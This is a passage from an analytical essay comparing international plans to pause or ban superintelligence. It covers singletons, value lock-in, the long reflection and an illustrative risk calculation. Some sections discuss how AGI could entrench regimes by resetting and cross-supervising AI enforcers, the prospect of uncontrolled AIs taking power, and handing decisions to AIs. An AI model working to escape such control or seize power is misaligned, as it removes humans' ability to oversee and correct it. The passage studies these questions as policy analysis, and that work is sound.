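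The same commenter compares Plan A to hoping that if several hostile superintelligences competed, some would ally with humans, when they could just as easily agree among themselves to leave humans with nothing. Voters could in theory insist on the better version of a plan, but the commenter doubts they would and concludes that only a shutdown avoids the problem.

Kokotajlo replied that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that a consortium of governments, some of them real democracies, is much less bad than a single dictator. He agreed that AI of this kind concentrates power by default, but said that Plan A resists this about as well as any available plan, except perhaps a shutdown. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he was not claiming that power would be less concentrated than it is today.

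The commenter's argument is strongest where the two governments want the same thing. Both would gain from reading their citizens' conversations and from giving small countries less say, so the protections against these would probably be the first to go. But China would not gain from giving up its ability to switch off American chips, or the United States from giving up its hold over Chinese ones. So the argument is a reason to expect the checks that protect everybody else to disappear, but not the checks between the two powers.

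It also applies to a shutdown. The governments enforcing one would do better under a version that let them keep their own secret project. They might be able to take less for themselves, because the world would have fewer chips and weaker AIs. But they would need great power over other countries to keep chips scarce and AIs weak, as the terms of the MIRI draft show.

### How the draft treaty treats outsiders

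In the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council acts only when all its members agree. Its initial members are the United States and China. Each can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs inspections, and together they can dismiss its director. In an emergency the director may tighten or loosen a limit alone, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

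The draft includes a procedure for disputes, which Plan A lacks. A government accused of breaking the rules has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then order more monitoring, make the country give up its chips, call for sanctions, or recommend force. But the council must be unanimous, so neither the United States nor China would have to accept a ruling against itself, and either could block an inspection of its own sites. They would restrain each other mainly by spying, which both promise not to obstruct.

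If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, any member may hack the project, seize its chips or bomb it. This applies even to countries that never signed. Members may use force only as a last resort. The attacker must explain publicly what would end the operation, and may not annex territory or overthrow the government. The other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

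A country that stayed out of the treaty could not own the chips or factories that members may keep under supervision. A member would gain little by leaving. It could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Afterwards, the remaining members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. By contrast, a state that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty can keep its reactors.

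Katzke and Futerman doubt that a treaty needs such strong enforcement. In *The Manhattan Trap* they argue that once leaders understand how dangerous a race would be for everyone, including the winner, the prospect of conflict may be enough to deter them. That might work on the United States and China, but it would do less to restrain a smaller government that thought the danger was exaggerated. Scher and colleagues wrote their rules on force with that kind of government in mind.

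### Whether two powers can be a singleton

The treaty's technical body is not a singleton, because the United States and China can overrule it and it has no army. It is less clear whether the two governments acting together would be a singleton. A singleton's decision-making agency can have parts, as a world republic's would, so the two governments could count as one agency if they always reached a single decision and both obeyed it.

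The two governments would still lack Bostrom's first power, because it includes preventing threats from inside. Either government could leave the council, and the other could not safely force it to return. Under Plan A, the two would go further and build kill switches into the chips. Scher and colleagues mention similar switches as an option but leave them out of their draft.

Mutual vulnerability could also make the deal as firm as a single state, because neither Washington nor Beijing might ever dare to leave if leaving meant losing most of the economy. The kill switches would still prevent either government from ruling the other. But the pair could look much like a singleton to Brazilians, because the switches would not help them if they objected to what the two governments had agreed.

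How much this would matter depends on Bostrom's second power, control over the domain's major features. The draft treaty would give its council little of this control beyond AI itself. Under Plan A, AI would do most of the work, so limits on compute would set the growth rate of whole economies, and permit sales would fund most people's income. A deal to slow AI down would therefore give its managers more control over ordinary life than a deal to stop it.

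In the scenario, a consortium of most major countries grows out of the American and Chinese deal over a year or two, and membership decides who else has a say. *AI 2040 Plan A* admits that it does not work out how much power each member would have. Countries that make chips or host data centres would have bargaining power. Mongolia, for instance, might demand part ownership of a data centre or access to what was going on inside it. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that democracies other than the United States would get much influence, because China would refuse any system in which they could outvote it.

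Citizens would have better evidence than under any of the earlier plans. If companies published how they trained their AIs, an expert could check whether one was secretly loyal to a president or biased towards its maker. Kokotajlo compares this to the list of ingredients on food. Publishing this information would make an abuse of power easier to notice, but courts and voters would still have to act on it. He agrees that transparency alone would not stop a president who wanted to be a dictator.

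The two schemes would also lock in different judgments. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, so their treaty would make everyone give up the benefits of stronger AI until the danger has passed. Kokotajlo's group doubts that such a halt would last and would rather use the time to build better AIs slowly. A country that feared mass unemployment more than extinction, or poverty more than either, might reject both schemes, but it would have little influence over the two governments making the choice.

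### Who can lift the limits

An amendment to the draft treaty would bind every member as soon as the American and Chinese governments agreed on it. Other countries could attend a review conference every three years and make suggestions, which the council could ignore. The ban would stay if China wanted to lift it and the United States did not, but if both wanted to lift it, nobody else could legally keep it in force, even though everyone would share the risk.

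*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such limits might end. The arms-control and environmental treaties it surveys mostly say how one country may leave, and none sets conditions for ending the whole agreement. An AI treaty needs such conditions because its supporters expect to build the technology eventually.

Writing good conditions for ending the ban is difficult. AI companies would work hard to satisfy them on paper, while anyone who profited from the ban would try to keep it after the danger had gone. A council of experts could judge instead, but member countries might disagree with it about which risks matter, and would see it as a limit on their sovereignty. A fixed end date is clear and has many precedents, but companies could spend the last years of the ban preparing to race.

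Finke recommends keeping the limits in place for a fixed period and founding a new organisation at the start to set the conditions for relaxing them afterwards. A country could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that length because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, so members could respond before an outsider overtook them. Scher and colleagues want a year's notice and the removal of the chips. Those terms would make leaving safer for everyone else but might persuade a government to cheat instead of leaving openly.

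Plan A has a target date of 2040 but no obligation to meet it. Kokotajlo says the pause can continue as long as alignment remains unsolved. Its managers could also shorten it if the deal seemed likely to collapse after an election. This flexibility is sensible, but it would let the governments controlling the pause decide when they had learned enough to end it.

The balance between rivals might also end at that point. In the scenario's epilogue, delegates use superintelligent advisers to negotiate a treaty on settling space. A reader asked why they wouldn't have the AIs work out all of morality first. One of the authors replied below the AI Futures Project's announcement that by then people should "mostly be handing off to the AIs". The author added that making AIs wise enough for this may be very difficult, and regretted that the group had not thought about it more carefully. Either government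 could still switch off the other's newest chips before that handover, but afterwards they would be relying on the AIs to let them do so.

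## Gains in coordination against lost options

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His 2005 paper gives reasons to fear a singleton and reasons to want one if it is good. Both sets of reasons apply to any actor that stops rival AI projects and then cannot be removed, whether a laboratory, a machine or two governments acting together.

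### Problems that independent powers may not solve

A singleton can change the rules for everyone at once, and Bostrom lists four problems that may have no other solution. One is the arms race, in which each power builds weapons because the others do, and all of them bear the cost even if no war follows. Another is a race to colonise space, which could be just as wasteful. Bostrom cites a model by Hanson in which competing colonists use up resources they might have shared.

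The third problem is extreme inequality. Whoever gained a decisive technological lead could harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. Bostrom suggests that a singleton created before anyone gained such a lead could share the benefits more fairly, and people might accept fair terms more readily before they knew who would win.

The fourth problem is evolution, which does not tend to favour what people value. Beings that cared only about multiplying would eventually fill the world if they left more copies of themselves than beings that enjoyed music or friendship, even though nobody had chosen this. A singleton could change which traits succeed, for example by limiting how fast anyone may multiply.

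In all four cases, a competitor that holds back alone achieves little because someone else takes its place, and a careful AI company has the same problem. Bostrom's later vulnerable world hypothesis adds the risk of inventions that would let a few people destroy civilisation.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that writers on the far future underestimate markets and democratic government. They compare these writers to Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industry but wrongly concluded that only a radical change of system could solve them. In their view, whoever first claims the resources of space will not necessarily keep the wealth, because trade moves resources to the people who can use them best, and an owner who hoards them encourages others to invent substitutes. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie had large early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither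 man's company dominates the world market today.

An early lead need not last forever. The American government broke up Rockefeller's company, but it could do so because it was far stronger than any oil firm, and no government stands above the states that might race for space or superintelligence. Correcting early industry also took generations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the past century's changes are squeezed into ten years. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and courts and elections might not keep up.

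Goldstein and Salib accept some large-scale authority. They imagine a civilisation spread over many planets, with layers of federation whose rules become weaker as they cover more people. The widest layer would do little more than keep the peace. This arrangement would deal with Bostrom's arms race if the widest layer could prevent wars, but that layer would then need enough force to overrule any planet that wanted war.

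### What a bad singleton would lack

Bostrom describes several ways the rest of the world limits the damage when a single country goes bad. The country may fall behind its competitors, or other states may invade it. Some of its people can emigrate. Inventions made elsewhere eventually reach it, and its reformers and revolutionaries can copy more successful societies. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, because nobody would live outside it.

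The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* says that the West's example played an important role in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, and that the new democracies of Spain and Portugal probably inspired others in Latin America during the 1980s and 1990s. It also objects to a plan for a 15 percent minimum tax on multinational companies, because countries could no longer compete by taxing less than that. Supporters of the tax regard that competition as a race to the bottom. People disagree about which kinds of competition correct mistakes and which do harm, and a singleton would decide the question for everyone.

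Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies within it. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) similarly argues that institutions can prevent empire and sustain different cultures without permanent war between them. Such variety would help with honest mistakes, since people could see that a neighbouring region was doing better, but it offers little protection against rulers who dislike the comparison and can close the region down.

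But outside pressure can correct only mistakes that someone survives. If an AI project killed everyone, no other country would be left to invade, take in refugees or set an example. How much it matters to lose these pressures therefore depends on how likely independent powers are to survive their mistakes.

### How AI could make a regime last

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other states defeated it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) uses it as an example of how foreign armies have ended regimes that hoped to be permanent. Other regimes have changed when a ruler died, when new technology favoured new values, or when soldiers and officials rebelled. Finnveden and his colleagues argue that AGI could remove all these causes of change, so that institutions could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They argue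 that this is feasible but do not predict that anyone will do it.

The institution would first have to preserve its goals. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology, and a written text records only a little of what its writers believed. With AGI, the institution could store an entire mind, either a digital copy of a founder or an AI that had studied the founders' intentions in detail, and consult it about every new question. To prevent errors, it could keep many copies and follow the majority. The chance that random damage corrupts most of them falls exponentially as the number of copies grows, and if there were copies on every continent, some would survive any local disaster.

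The institution would then need loyal enforcers. AI systems could fill that role, but their goals might change as they learn. To prevent this, the institution could often reset its AIs to a tested state and have fresh copies supervise the experienced ones. If a certain argument reliably led the AIs to reject the founding goals, the institution could keep them from encountering it. An institution determined enough to prevent change could halt philosophy, or even all technological progress, so that no unfamiliar questions arose.

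Finally, the institution must have no rivals. An institution that dominated the world's economy and armies would have the resources to watch everyone closely enough to keep them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a competitor of similar strength, or escaping to uninhabited parts of space. An actor that stops rival AI projects would already be doing much of this.

Finnveden and colleagues consider their argument solid on preserving goals and defeating rivals, and are somewhat less sure about loyalty. Their institution must have solved an easier version of the alignment problem than AI companies face. It would need only human-level AI, and it could test that AI slowly because it would have banned everyone else's AI. If nobody solves even this easier problem, they think AIs that nobody controls will probably end up in power.

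Hanson doubts that an immortal ruler would have stable values. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he observes that cities, nations and firms have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly, and that software decays even though it doesn't age. These comparisons are a good reason not to assume stability. But the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* depends much less on long life than on being able to restore officials to the state they were in when their institution was founded, which no city has been able to do. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

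Even a regime that did not at first intend to be permanent might secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to secure itself for centuries. Finnveden and colleagues point out that much of the effort comes early, for example in setting up central enforcement of international agreements, and that further stability may then take little extra work. An actor created to stop AI projects for five years would already have done much of that early work.

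### The lock-in paradox

Preventing lock-in may require locking something in. The philosopher William MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In passages that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, MacAskill argues that if everything were left to competition, the ideologies best at gaining military power and eliminating competitors would eventually suppress the others. To prevent this, people would have to fix a few institutions and ideas in place. His candidates include certain forms of free speech and perhaps international rules against any country becoming too populous.

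A ban on superintelligence could be a limited lock-in that fixes one rule to keep many other choices open. *AGI and Lock-in* includes a compatible proposal for an institution that resists all changes except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. But such an institution could protect either elections or a dictator, and whoever controlled its instructions could switch it from one to the other.

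MacAskill, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), expects another benefit. If everyone could see that nobody could lock in their values, nobody would have to cut corners to lock in theirs first. This is a strong argument for a credible ban, because governments race partly out of fear that a rival will win permanently. But they would have to believe the guarantee, and they might fear a body powerful enough to enforce it more than any rival.

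### The long reflection and Hanson's objection

Proposals for a long reflection take the idea of option value very far. The long reflection is MacAskill's ideal, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes his picture of perhaps ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years. Other proposals range from centuries to millions of years, according to Hanson (2021) in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*.

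*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* excerpts Hanson's objection that ordinary life is full of practically irreversible change. He argues that people's small choices tend to push in the same direction and, within a few decades, add up to changes that would be enormously difficult to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take coordination "vastly stronger and more intrusive" than preventing nuclear war or an asteroid strike, and he thinks it would deserve to be called world government. Such a government could let people argue for change, but it would have to stop them from carrying it out.

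He also doubts that the reflection would end. After several centuries people would be used to a static world, and many would consider it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could block the decision, perhaps forever. The American and Chinese vetoes in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues carry the same risk.

One reader replied that the world could allow changes that were very hard to reverse, as long as it strictly forbade those that were irreversible even in principle. Hanson answered that if cost is no object, perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible. This is a serious problem for a reflection that tries to keep every option open, but less so for a ban on superintelligence, which aims to prevent extinction and permanent loss of control. Hanson himself treats preventing a few specific catastrophes as much easier than a general halt, though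 the difference in difficulty would shrink if dangerous AI could eventually run on household computers.

Safety may also have to come before the long reflection, and achieving it could require an irreversible choice. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* argues that eliminating the risk of nuclear war, for example, might require a global government, or one dominant state with all the nuclear weapons. Whether to create either is the kind of question the reflection is supposed to answer.

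*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that people in a static world might reason badly. In war and commerce, people suffer for misunderstanding reality. Without that pressure or economic growth, ideas might spread because they were enjoyable or raised a believer's status, and people might use moral arguments mainly to win a larger share of a fixed supply of wealth. MacAskill hopes that migration would show which societies are better to live in, but a population cap could force the most attractive countries to turn migrants away. These objections are much weaker against a halt to one technology, because companies and countries would still compete in everything else.

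### Pauses that go wrong

Even a temporary halt can do harm. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes they have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence could extend this to 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40. People who cared only about their expected years of life would therefore accept any risk below 97 percent if the alternative were never to build it.

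Waiting can still be worthwhile by this standard if researchers use the time well. One version of the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* starts with a 50 percent risk of disaster. If research reduces the risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If research halves the risk each year, the best delay is 3.9 years, and if it achieves nothing, there is no reason to wait. Counting future generations would change the calculation greatly. Bostrom cites his 2003 paper, which showed that even a very long delay can then be best in theory if it reduces the risk of extinction.

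He then lists ways a pause could backfire. Governments might exempt military projects, which would reduce democratic oversight and make an AI-assisted coup more likely. Research could move to covert programmes or less cooperative countries. Progress could be explosive when the pause ended, as it could if Plan A collapsed. A brief moratorium could become a permanent ban without anyone formally deciding on one. And governments might build a strong control apparatus to enforce the pause, which could push the world towards totalitarianism.

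These dangers depend on who does the pausing. If the leading company uses its lead to be careful, its pause lasts only until a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive, although leads are now short. A government moratorium could last longer but brings more risk of bureaucracy and militarisation. A tightly enforced international ban might avoid secret military races, but it is the most likely to become permanent, because no rival country could continue the work and so end the pause.

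Bostrom compares indefinite delay to the hesitation of a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. Even if everyone is rational, each new set of decision-makers might be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, and worries more about delay under a single dominant actor or an international body with broad control over the timing.

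His tentative advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI, then perhaps pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, when researchers can test the real system. If he is right about when safety research works best, a late pause gains more than an early one of the same length. But it would also come when developers would have the most to gain by ignoring it.

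### An illustration with invented numbers

This example illustrates how the two dangers compare, using probabilities that nobody has measured. Suppose ten projects are trying to build superintelligence, and each independently has a 1 percent chance every year of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance that all ten avoid disaster for 20 years is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, so the chance of disaster is about 87 percent. If better safety methods cut each project's risk by a fifth every year, the chance of disaster falls to 39 percent.

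Suppose a stopping actor prevents every disaster while it is in charge, but has a 5 percent chance each year of becoming impossible to remove. The chance that this happens within five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Within 20 years, it is about 64 percent.

Finally, suppose the actor plans to stop the projects for only five years, as an interim authority might, and that safety research during this time reduces each project's later risk to 0.2 percent a year. In 23 percent of cases, the actor never gives up power. In the other 77 percent, the projects resume, with a 26 percent chance of disaster over the remaining 15 years. This adds 20 percentage points, so the chance of either bad outcome is about 43 percent.

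A five-year stop therefore halves the danger if the risk would otherwise have stayed constant, and slightly increases it if the risk would have fallen anyway. Other assumptions change the result again:

| Assumption about the risk from each project | Bad outcome within 20 years, no stop | Bad outcome within 20 years, five-year stop |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1%, or at 0.2% after a stop | 87% | 43% |
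| Falls by a fifth each year without a stop, but stays at 0.2% after one | 39% | 43% |
| Falls by a fifth each year the projects run, starting from 0.2% after a stop | 39% | 30% |
| Falls by a fifth each year the projects run, but the stop teaches nothing, so it restarts at 1% | 39% | 52% |
| Constant at 1%, or at 0.2% after a stop, but all ten projects fail together or not at all | 18% | 25% |

Whether a stop is worth the danger depends heavily on how much safety researchers can learn without building the most advanced AI. If they can learn a great deal, the five-year stop is the better choice even if the original risk was already falling. If they need the forbidden systems to learn, the world risks permanent rule by a single decision-maker and then faces the original danger anyway.

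The 20-year cutoff also matters. *The Time of Perils* (2025) gives a similar calculation for all threats to humanity, in which a constant 17 percent risk per century of extinction or irreversible collapse adds up to 84 percent over 1,000 years. In the example, ten projects with a constant risk of 0.2 percent a year each would have an even chance of disaster after about 35 years. If each project's risk starts at 1 percent a year and keeps falling by a fifth annually, the total stays below 40 percent however long they run. Lowering the risk once only postpones the disaster, so the projects would have to keep getting safer after the stop.

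The 5 percent figure is the hardest to defend, because it would be very different for a treaty council than for a laboratory with a superintelligence. The stop would do better than no stop if the yearly chance of permanent rule were below about 3.8 percent in the second row of the table, or below 29 percent in the first. The example also assumes that nobody can seize permanent power while the ten projects compete, which makes the race look safer than it is. If the race, including any race that resumed after the stop, carried a 1 percent yearly chance of such a seizure, the figures in the second row would become 50 percent without a stop and 51 percent with one.

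In the example so far, every permanent ruler counts as a bad outcome, but some, such as Bostrom's democratic world republic, might govern well. If half of all permanent rulers did, the chance of a bad outcome with a five-year stop would fall from 43 to 31 percent, below the 39 percent for a race that was becoming safer.

Adding the two bad outcomes together also treats them as equally bad. Most people would probably consider extinction worse than bad rule, since people under a bad government are still alive. In the second row, the five-year stop is better if permanent rule is less than 84 percent as bad as the disaster. If it is less than about half as bad, a 20-year stop is better still, despite its 64 percent chance of never ending. But a regime that kept billions of people in misery for millions of years might be worse than extinction. Permanent rule would have to be almost three times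 as bad as the disaster for ten projects with a constant risk to be better than a five-year stop.
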